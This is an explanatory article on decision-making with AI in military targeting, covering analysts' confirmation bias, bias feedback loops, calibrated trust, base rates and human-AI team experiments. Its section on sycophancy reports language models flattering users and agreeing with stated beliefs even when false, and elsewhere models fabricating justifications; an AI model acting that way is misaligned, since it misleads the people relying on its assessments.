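Under Bayes' rule, a hunch belongs only in the starting odds. An analyst who also lets it reduce the weight of contrary evidence counts it twice. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tested US Army intelligence analysts for biases of this kind in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. Working in pairs, the analysts studied a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each round. In each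 round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the pairs rated how strongly each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted the route they thought most likely.

The analysts' confidence tended to rise whichever route their pair had started with, even though the reports supported the two leading routes equally. They sought confirming evidence and gave it significantly more weight than contrary evidence. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but often treated them as neutral and sometimes as enemy deception.

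This kind of discounting can make an operator and system much too confident. If the pair is choosing between two routes and starts out 60% confident in one, nine reports for that route and nine against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, cancel out and should leave its confidence at 60%. If the pair gives the contrary reports half weight, meaning an exponent of ½ in the kind of formula Rastogi and colleagues use, its confidence rises to 97%.

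Cheikes and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original study, ran a similar test on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had experience as intelligence analysts. Participants judged three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, using 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The more confident they were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated later evidence in its favour, with a correlation of 0.31. Participants misread evidence outright, scoring it in the opposite direction from the researchers, in only 14 of 984 ratings, and the correlation remained when the researchers removed those 14. The correlation was weaker among people with analytical experience (0.23) than among the rest (0.47).

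Because the bias lay in how the evidence was weighted, it is hard to correct. A colleague can point to a sentence that an analyst has misread, but has no agreed figure to appeal to when the analyst accepts that the report counts against the favoured route and thinks it counts only slightly.

The study is small, and because nobody has settled what caused the explosion, the researchers used their own ratings in place of a known right answer. Some of the correlation may also reflect knowledge rather than bias. A participant who knew a lot about static electricity could reasonably have favoured the explanation that involved it and found the later evidence for it more convincing.

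Analysts did better in a more recent study. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. They designed the problems so that people's answers would show how they had weighed the evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against, 19% relied only on evidence that fitted a hypothesis, and 15% relied only on evidence that didn't. When university staff and students saw one of the same problems in the same layout, 62% gave the answer expected from someone who counts only supporting evidence. Most of the Dutch group also changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

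Differences between the two tasks help reconcile these findings. The Army analysts had committed to a route before the contrary reports arrived, and they had to work out what each report meant. The Dutch analysts had no earlier answer to defend, and their matrix already showed which hypothesis each item fitted. An analyst who searches a system with a hunch in mind is closer to the Army analysts, and can also choose which evidence to retrieve, which nobody in the Dutch study could do.

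### A model that agrees with its user

The system in Moore's scenario follows an instruction to find support, but sycophancy can tilt the answer even when the user asks for a straightforward assessment. The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, that for this reason today's chatbots try to please users by giving the answers they expect, even when these are false. Russell was giving an expert opinion without measurements, but developers have also seen the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company traced part of the problem to a training signal that used people's thumbs-up and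 thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy changes how strongly a model's answer counts as evidence. Suppose a truck has a 50% chance of being a launcher, and an analyst asks a model to assess the reports about it. If the question is neutral, the model answers "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 20% of other trucks. If the analyst first says they believe the truck is a launcher, those rates rise to 95% and 60%. The table shows what the analyst should conclude from each answer.

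| How the analyst asks | After the answer "launcher" | After the answer "not a launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 80% | 20% |
| After stating a belief that it is a launcher | 61% | 11% |

The model tends to agree with its user, so once an analyst has stated a view, the model's agreement is much weaker evidence for that view and its disagreement is stronger evidence against it. An analyst who is reassured by agreement and dismisses disagreement as a glitch is giving most weight to the weaker evidence.

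The rates in this example are invented, but a staff could measure the real ones for its own model by taking old cases whose answers it now knows and putting each to the model twice, once with an analyst's opinion in the prompt and once without. The test would need to include the kind of questions that come up in operations, where the model has little knowledge to draw on. Agreement with a user's opinion may well be strongest on these questions, as anchoring was in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

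Even if the operator words a question neutrally, a remark ten messages earlier that the house looks wrong can still affect the reply. Starting a new conversation removes the remark, unless the tool carries notes over between sessions.

Some agreement between the system and an experienced analyst is legitimate, because the analyst's belief is evidence. But the analyst can't then treat the system's answer as a second opinion, just as the planner couldn't treat the figure of twelve launchers as one.

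CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can also fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A fabricated item can do more damage than a true one from a one-sided search, but it is probably easier to catch, because an analyst who asks for the underlying document will find that it doesn't exist.

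### Asking for the other side

The same tools that can collect 15,000 items in seconds can find contrary evidence, such as the tile shop's invoice, just as quickly if someone asks for it. An analyst with doubts once needed days of reading to check them, and no wartime staff could spare that time. Moore appears to hold a similar view. According to Young Journalists Club, Moore told Federal News Network in October that the speed of AI should leave more room for human judgement, and stressed the need to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before a final decision.

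A request for contrary evidence is a one-sided search too. A system told to show that the house is not a militia commander's might return another 15,000 true items, such as school runs and grocery bills, but a commander's house would have those too. Comparing the house with others avoids this problem. The analyst could run the original query on 20 nearby houses that nobody suspects. The original result means very little if the query returns as many items for 12 of those houses as for the suspect one, and a good deal more if it does so for none.

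Looking for support is not always a mistake. Cheikes and colleagues cite the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who argued that while a hypothesis is still vague, testing what it predicts may be the only way to discover that it is false. An analyst who thinks that weapons reach the house every Thursday can look for the deliveries. This is a useful test because the search may find none, whereas a request for anything suspicious about a house will almost always return something.

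The evidence on whether people seek information against their own view when they are free to is mixed and mostly indirect. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues in which 191 law students read about a suspect and then chose what to ask. The students picked significantly more questions that could point away from guilt than questions that could confirm it, and afterwards they rated guilt as less likely. All of them had just been either trained in a method for comparing hypotheses or told about cognitive bias, so they may have sought disconfirming evidence more than people without that preparation would. In an earlier trial, half of 50 intelligence analysts learned the same method. Those in this half who went on to name signs to watch for in future were as likely to name disconfirming signs as confirming ones. Tolcott and colleagues, by contrast, found that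 their analysts sought confirmation.

None of these experiments had people putting queries to an AI system. A staff could test the question more directly by counting how often operators ask for evidence against a nomination in the query logs of Maven and similar tools. But Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is trying to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affect them. A former senior military official who had worked on putting AI into combat settings suggested to the outlet that the pace and urgency of deployment might be the reason.

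## Do biases grow when operator and system learn from each other?

Once a model has learned from an analyst who mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher, it can pass the error back to people. Analysts who work with the model for months may begin to see tankers as launchers even before it marks them, and their approvals then become labels for the next version. Whether the error grows or dies out depends on how much the model amplifies the errors in analysts' labels, how much of the model's error analysts absorb, and whether any outside source corrects the labels.

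Predictive policing is a civilian example. *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) cites work by Lum and Isaac on software that sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes. The patrols make more arrests there, which are then added to the records. Sycophancy arises in a similar way, because users' ratings are used to train the model.

### Where the first error comes from

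The loop starts from an error, which can come from training data. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes several ways this could happen. SIPRI uses "bias" to mean a system's unintended and unfair lean for or against certain groups of people. For example, if skewed media coverage fills the internet with pictures of dark-skinned terrorists, a model trained on those pictures may be more likely to mark black people as threats. The people who label the data and design the algorithm also add their own assumptions.

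Some of these assumptions enter through proxies, which are measurable signs that stand in for something nobody can measure directly, such as membership of an armed group. Armed forces used proxies in targeting before they had AI. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), a short account of the SIPRI research, gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may use them too. Similarly, a group of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating.

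A proxy that is good evidence in one place can be nearly worthless in another. Suppose 80% of an armed group's members use prepaid phones, compared with 20% of civilians in the capital. A prepaid phone there has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a district of migrant workers where 70% of civilians use them, the ratio is only about 1.1. A model trained on data from the capital will overrate the evidence against everyone in that district with a prepaid phone.

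Data can also go out of date during a war. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. A model trained on data with few wheelchairs may miss many of the civilians near a target. SIPRI's report draws on published work, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It explains how bias could enter these systems, but doesn't measure it in any system in service.

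### How a model exaggerates a small bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people into a model and back into other people, using experiments with 1,401 participants in all. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On new arrays, half of them sad, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

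The model exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so their answers were a weak guide to what a sad array looks like. When labels are this unreliable, a model can match more of them by favouring the more common answer. The researchers tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% marked "sad". The model leaned towards "sad" by the same 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but called every array sad when they were random.

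If the same holds in targeting, exaggeration should be worst where analysts' labels are least consistent, as with blurred pictures or judgements about who belongs to an armed group. It should be milder for trucks seen in clear desert light.

### How users take on the model's errors

Another 50 people then did the face task with the biased model. They answered first, saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the model disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for a group that saw other people's answers. Their first answers also drifted, from "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the model to 61% in the last of six blocks of trials. They had learned the model's bias and weren't just anchoring on a displayed answer, because they gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for that array.

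The bias toward answering "more sad" didn't grow when people replaced the model in the chain. Participants who had studied the original answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53%. Those who then worked with these participants' answers stayed close to 50%. Beliefs about the source also mattered. Participants who thought the model was a person ended at about 55%, as did those who thought human answers came from an AI.

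People also learn from accurate systems. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points in the same direction. The shift was about 5 points among 50 other people who worked only with that algorithm, and for longer. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Asking operators is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system has changed their judgement.

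*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making such errors once the system is gone. Participants classified simulated tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light, a task that people working alone did almost perfectly. A fictitious AI gave them correct advice on every kind of sample except one, which it always got wrong. The researchers later switched the AI off. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test with an added warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives people's error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

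| Experiment | With the AI | After its withdrawal | People working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, with warning | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

In the second experiment in the table, the comparison group worked alone before receiving the AI's advice. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37%, so doing the task well unaided first did not protect them. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough either, since 81% of the experiment's participants said they had noticed some. The errors also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. After the AI was gone, people who had used it were more likely than others to sort these samples as it would have.

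The 2026 experiment involved 243 people, including a group that never had the AI. Errors persisted again, but the evidence that the warning helped was weaker. The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and the later gap between 15% and 24% wasn't significant either. A more specific message did better in a separate experiment with 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples while using it, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy.

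The same two researchers ran the replication, so it counts for less than an independent one would. The 2026 task took about 13 minutes, so "after withdrawal" means minutes later. The participants were not experts. Glickman and Sharot's face experiment independently supports the idea that people's own judgement shifts while they use a biased system, but they leave open how long the shift lasts. The nearest evidence from working professionals is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described by Vicente and Matute. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively worked out its criteria.

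### Whether a second turn would make it worse

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but the experiment went round only once. They didn't train a second model on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Rough arithmetic shows what a second turn would depend on. The original labels leaned 3 points towards "sad", the model leaned 15, and its users leaned 11 by the end. The model therefore multiplied the lean by about 5, and users absorbed about three-quarters of the result:

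$$\text{new lean} = \text{old lean} \times 5 \times 0.75 \approx 3.7 \times \text{old lean}$$

If both factors stayed the same, the next turn would take the lean from 11 points to about 40, but they may well change. With clean labels, the model wouldn't exaggerate, and the lean would shrink by a quarter each turn. In the experiments with dots, people absorbed only 8% to 20% of the algorithm's error. At 20%, even a fivefold exaggeration would only keep the lean constant. Because both factors vary with the task, an armed force can't tell from the face experiment whether its own errors are growing.

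### When approvals become labels

Approving a wrong nomination can also put the error back into the data, even if the operator has learned nothing from the system. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Operators approve all 900 correct nominations and catch 40 of the wrong ones. The other 60 enter the records as confirmed targets. Operators have then approved 960 nominations, or 96%, although the system's *precision*, the share of its nominations that are right, is only 90%.

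The operators have helped, since about 94% of the approved list is right. But a unit that tests its software against their approvals will report a precision of 96%. The reported figure improves as the checking gets worse:

| Wrong nominations caught | Agreement with the system | True precision | Errors recorded as confirmed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 20 |
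| 40 | 96% | 90% | 60 |
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 100 |

A commander who sees that operators agree with the system 96% of the time might reasonably decide to shorten reviews. If operators then catch fewer errors, agreement rises further, which seems to justify the decision.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers often use agreement with an AI to measure whether people trust it to the right degree, although the AI may change the beliefs its users judge it by. For the same reason, recording an analyst's judgement before showing the system's label protects against anchoring on that label, but not against what the analyst has learned from thousands of earlier ones.

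Retraining on the approvals can make the error permanent. Suppose all 100 wrong nominations are fuel tankers of one type, which the model could learn to distinguish from launchers. Operators approved 60 of them as launchers and corrected the other 40, so a model that gives each vehicle type its most common label in the records will still label them all launchers. If operators had caught 60, the same procedure would have removed the error. Whether retraining helps or does harm therefore depends on whether operators catch most errors of a given kind. Adding labels from a more reliable source, such as captured vehicles, would make harm less likely.

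Operators' approvals can also make a weak proxy look stronger. Suppose 80 of 100 known fighters use prepaid phones, and operators wrongly confirm 60 civilians as fighters after the system picked them partly for using such phones. Prepaid phone users then make up 140 of the 160 people recorded as fighters. The recorded rate has risen from 80% to 88%, although fighters' habits have not changed.

### Why a strike seldom corrects the label

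A mistaken strike often destroys the evidence that would have exposed the mistake, whereas a person arrested by mistake can still answer questions and contest the charge. After the staff hits the tanker, the drone films a burning wreck with no visible hose fittings or launch rail. If a fierce fire follows 90% of strikes on launchers and 80% of strikes on tankers (both invented figures), the fire has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 and is almost no help in identifying the truck.

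Damage assessment may not show whether the target was correctly identified, because it mainly checks whether the weapon destroyed the object. An analyst who sees the wreck of a supposed launcher can truthfully record a successful hit, and the entry becomes "launcher destroyed". If no missiles come from the valley afterwards, the strike may have destroyed a launcher, or there may never have been one there. The same problem arises with people killed after a system scored them as likely fighters. Their phones go silent whether or not they belonged to an armed group, and nobody can question them.

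Civilians the software failed to detect may be missing from the record for a similar reason. If nobody reaches the site to count the dead, the low estimate of harm remains uncorrected, and later estimates may rely on it.

After a strike, the staff can still re-examine earlier pictures, and relatives, journalists or troops who reach the site may identify the wreck. But someone then has to trace the finding back to the original label and change it, along with any copies in training sets. A nomination that operators reject is easier to check, because the truck is still there and a drone can follow it to a filling station. But a busy staff has little reason to use flying hours on a truck it has decided not to attack.

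### Which links have evidence

The laboratory evidence covers the middle of the loop better than its return path.

| Link | In the laboratory | In armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns people's bias from their labels | Shown | Inferred; SIPRI uses hypothetical cases |
| The model exaggerates the bias | Shown for noisy labels | Inferred |
| Users absorb the model's errors | Shown, including after withdrawal | Inferred |
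| Approvals become training labels | Not tested in these experiments | Inferred |
| Past results shape new nominations | Not tested in these experiments | Reported for Maven |
| Strikes destroy correcting evidence | Not tested in these experiments | Inferred |

The Maven entry cites Klare's report that the system can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes. This shows how a wrong verdict could affect the next search, but not that one has. Using proxies in targeting is an established practice, but the claim that operators' approvals then strengthen a bad proxy is an inference.

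Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Nadibaidze and colleagues say that without privileged access it is hard to tell what part such a system played in a particular use of force. But armed forces and their suppliers can find out whether a model trains on operators' approvals and how many of those approvals anyone has checked against independent evidence.

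## When should an operator follow the system, and is the pair better than either alone?

An analyst who checks the label "launcher" can follow it or reject it, and the label can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance: a real launcher stays on the list | Under-reliance: a real launcher drops off the list |
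| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a fuel tanker goes forward as a launcher | Correct override: the tanker comes off the list |

Over-reliance covers omission errors as well as commission errors, because a missing box is advice too.

An agreement rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. Suppose a system labels 100 vehicles as launchers or other vehicles and gets 80 right. Two analysts each accept 80 of its labels.

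| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Analyst B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

An operator can agree with the system exactly as often as it is right and still miss most of its errors. Operators A and B both agree with the system 80% of the time, which equals its accuracy. A follows 95% of the right labels and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. B follows 80% of both, so B's overrides have nothing to do with the system's errors, and B would have done better to accept everything. Measuring agreement separately for right and wrong labels shows this difference.

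These rates don't show how the advice changed the analyst's judgements. If the analyst's judgement before seeing the advice is on record, staff can also count how often the analyst switches to a right label and how often to a wrong one.

### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the usual account of how much an operator should trust a system. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

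Lee and See added two requirements that an analyst can fail even when their trust is right on average. *Resolution* is how much trust rises and falls with the system's capability. Suppose a model gets 95% of its labels right in the desert and 55% under trees, and half the pictures come from each. An analyst who gives every label a 75% chance of being right is correct on average, but checks too much in the desert and too little in the woods. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. An analyst's trust lacks specificity if they believe a system's estimate of civilian harm because its vehicle labels are good, or if they trust Maven's new language model because they trusted the old one.

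People may not learn such distinctions just by using a system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain each judge an AI's output on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Their ratings did not get closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases. They also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. Only one briefing reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of single cases. It added a demonstration that blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. The participants were lay people doing a short task, and they never found out which predictions were right. Image analysts have more skill, but they often lack that feedback too.

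Benk and Sokol object to applying the idea of calibration too widely, because it presupposes a fixed question with a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who follows a system's recommendation for the shortest path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and gets hurt. The recommendation was correct, but the hiker needed to ask a different question.

Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal theory wouldn't solve this on its own, because it can work out the best use of advice only after someone has settled the decision maker's goals and options. Their criticism is strongest for advice on plans. A staff can in principle check whether a truck labelled a launcher is one. There is no comparable way to check the decision to attack the valley, and even a perfect ranking of aircraft wouldn't settle whether to attack.

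### Right on 95% of buildings, wrong on half the nominations

Even where there is an answer key, a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether to follow it. Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings, 50 of them military. The system finds 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the non-military ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
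| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

On average, the system is right on 947.5 buildings, or about 95%, but only 45 of the 92.5 it nominates are military, or 49%. A nomination multiplies the odds that a building is military by the likelihood ratio, 90/5 = 18, raising them from 1/19 to 18/19.

A system that never flagged anything would be right on 950 buildings, slightly more than this one, but it would miss every target. When targets are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how many civilian buildings there are.

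How much an analyst should rely on the system also depends on which answer it gives. An unflagged building is civilian 99.4% of the time, while a flagged one is civilian about half the time. An analyst who has learned that the system is "95% accurate" will probably trust both answers equally.

The 49% figure holds only for this town. In a town with 10 military buildings among 1,000, the same system would flag 9 of them and about 50 civilian ones. Only 15% of its nominations would then be right, though nothing on the screen would look different. The base rate also falls during a war if the staff strikes the obvious targets first and keeps searching among what remains.

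### How sure is sure enough to act?

The probability that makes action worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that a building is military, acting has the lower expected loss when

$$p > \frac{\text{loss from a wrong strike}}{\text{loss from a wrong strike} + \text{loss from a missed target}}.$$

Suppose a staff judges that striking a civilian building is nine times as bad as leaving a military one alone. The threshold for striking is then 90%, far above the 49% chance that a flag is right. To reach 90%, the staff needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. A second check that confirmed 95% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones would provide this, as long as its mistakes were independent of the system's.

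Whether an operator should follow the system depends on what action that involves. A second look takes a few minutes of drone time, so it has a much lower threshold than a strike. A 49% flag is a good reason to send a drone for another look, but not to order a strike.

The legal duty to verify a target still applies when an operator uses the formula. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. If in doubt, they must presume that a house or school is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

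The formula uses only the evidence already available, whereas the duty to verify requires the staff to gather more when feasible. A staff with a drone overhead and an hour to spare has to look again even if the odds have already passed its threshold. The staff also chooses the losses that go into the formula. If it counted both mistakes as equally bad, the threshold would drop to 50% and one weak clue on top of the flag would be enough, even though verification would be just as feasible as before.

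A label such as "person" can also be accurate without helping anyone make the legal distinction between a fighter and a civilian. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson said that Microsoft, in early work on recognition models for Maven, found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. She stressed that this case does not represent today's models.

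### What two judges can achieve together

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. How much better can an analyst perform with such a system than alone?

According to Pentagon figures from 2024 or earlier, human analysts were 84% accurate and Maven was 60% accurate. These figures are too old to describe the current models, but they make a useful worked example. In late 2017, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported about 80% accuracy for the first algorithm a week into its combat trials. That figure covered people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, so the difference between 80% and 60% doesn't show that Maven became less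 accurate.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven made targeting more accurate.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the analyst and the system make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 objects:

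| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 504 | 336 |
| Analyst wrong | 96 | 64 |

An analyst who always defers to the system gets 60% of the objects right, and one who never defers gets 84%. An analyst who could always tell when the system was right and when their own judgment was right would reach 93.6%, because both are wrong about the remaining 64 objects.

No real analyst can always choose correctly between their own answer and the system's. The two disagree about 432 objects, and the analyst is right about 336 of those, or 78%. An analyst who knows only the overall accuracy figures should therefore never switch to the system's answer. Switching helps only if the analyst has some further clue about when the system does better, such as the type of terrain.

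If *a* is the share of the 96 cases in which the analyst rightly switches, and *b* the share of the 336 in which the analyst wrongly switches, then

$$\text{pair's accuracy (\%)} = 84 + 9.6a - 33.6b.$$

The pair beats the analyst only if *a* is more than 3.5 times *b*. If an analyst switches to the system's answer in half of the cases where only the system is right (*a* = 0.5) and in a fifth of those where only the system is wrong (*b* = 0.2), the analyst resolves 73% of the disagreements correctly. The pair's accuracy is still only 82%, below the 84% the analyst would have reached alone.

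The system can still be useful to an analyst who never defers to it. When the two agree, they are right 89% of the time, and 96 of the analyst's 160 errors occur when they disagree. A staff with time to re-examine only some objects should start with the disagreements.

The ceiling of 93.6% assumes that the analyst's and the system's errors are independent. The next table keeps the analyst's accuracy at 84% and the system's at 60%, but varies how many of the analyst's errors the system shares.

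| Share of the analyst's errors that the system also makes | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 40% (independent) | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| 70% | 11.2% | 88.8% |
| All | 16% | 84% |

In the last row, even a perfect choice between the analyst's answer and the system's would be no more accurate than the analyst alone. The two are likely to make the same errors when they work from the same blurred image, or when the system was trained on analysts' labels. An analyst who sees the system's label before judging also adopts some of its errors.

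Suppose an armed force is considering buying a model that is right 80% of the time but shares 70% of the analyst's errors. The pair could then be right at most 88.8% of the time, less than with a model that is right 60% of the time but whose errors are independent of the analyst's. The 80% model would still be easier to use, because its advice is wrong half as often. The armed force therefore needs to test the pair rather than the model alone.

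### What experiments on pairs have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) on tasks where people chose among set options, as an analyst does with a label.

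The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks, two of which are shown in the table. The last column shows how the pair would perform if it always chose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's, assuming their errors were independent.

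| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overriding the AI, and their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers compared different experiments and did not vary people's skill directly.

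Comparing the pair with the better of operator or system alone is a strict test, because the researchers identified the better performer from the results, whereas a staff has to choose in advance. In targeting, the law may also rule out using the system alone, in which case the pair's improvement over people alone matters more. The 2024 review makes the same point about work where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation.

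The pattern has held with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a review that AI agents conduct and update. Its October 2026 edition covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Pairs again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), and the average pair would outscore about 70% of people working without AI. Pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

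Pairs did better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the task. That fits the arithmetic above, because an analyst who does a separate part of the work doesn't have to guess when to override. But the researchers warn that these comparisons can't establish cause, and that results varied widely between experiments. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update also left out simple classifiers, so the 2024 review is a closer guide to systems that draw boxes around trucks, while the update is more relevant to language models that draft plans.

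If Maven's models were still worse than analysts, these findings would favour the pair. As the models improve, the pair should still outperform people alone but may do worse than the model alone. An armed force can't tell which situation it is in unless it measures the performance of the analysts, the model and the pair.

### The Air Force's battle-planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build planning tools on site, and military staff try them in simulated battles.

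In the first experiment, in summer 2025, staff with AI worked seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors on a par with human ones. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the same staff did one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

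The second experiment, in July 2025, involved matching weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general told reporters that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

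The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software's accuracy matched people's. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the officer in charge says that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. Both statements can be true, because people's plans contain errors too. But more plans mean more invalid ones. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a 70% validity rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 invalid ones. The tools ranked their solutions so that nobody had to read them all, but an operator who reads only the top few depends on the ranking.

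In the third experiment, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48% of their plans were viable. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the conditions favoured the software. The officer in charge listed several of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The participants were trained mainly in air operations, but the problems were unfamiliar and also involved ships, satellites and jamming. The organisers gave them one hour and deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand. The 97% is the score of the best-scoring of several tools, chosen after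 the experiment. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The two percentages compare people's plans with the software's, but don't measure the quality of the plans people chose with the software's help. The second experiment compared crews with and without the tools, but its published results don't include how many invalid recommendations the operators caught. That number matters most if people find the problems hard. A planner whose own plans fail half the time may not notice that a machine's plan has the wrong sensor, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

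One lieutenant in the third experiment said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased the lieutenant's trust. To calibrate their trust, operators would also need to know which 20% to fix.

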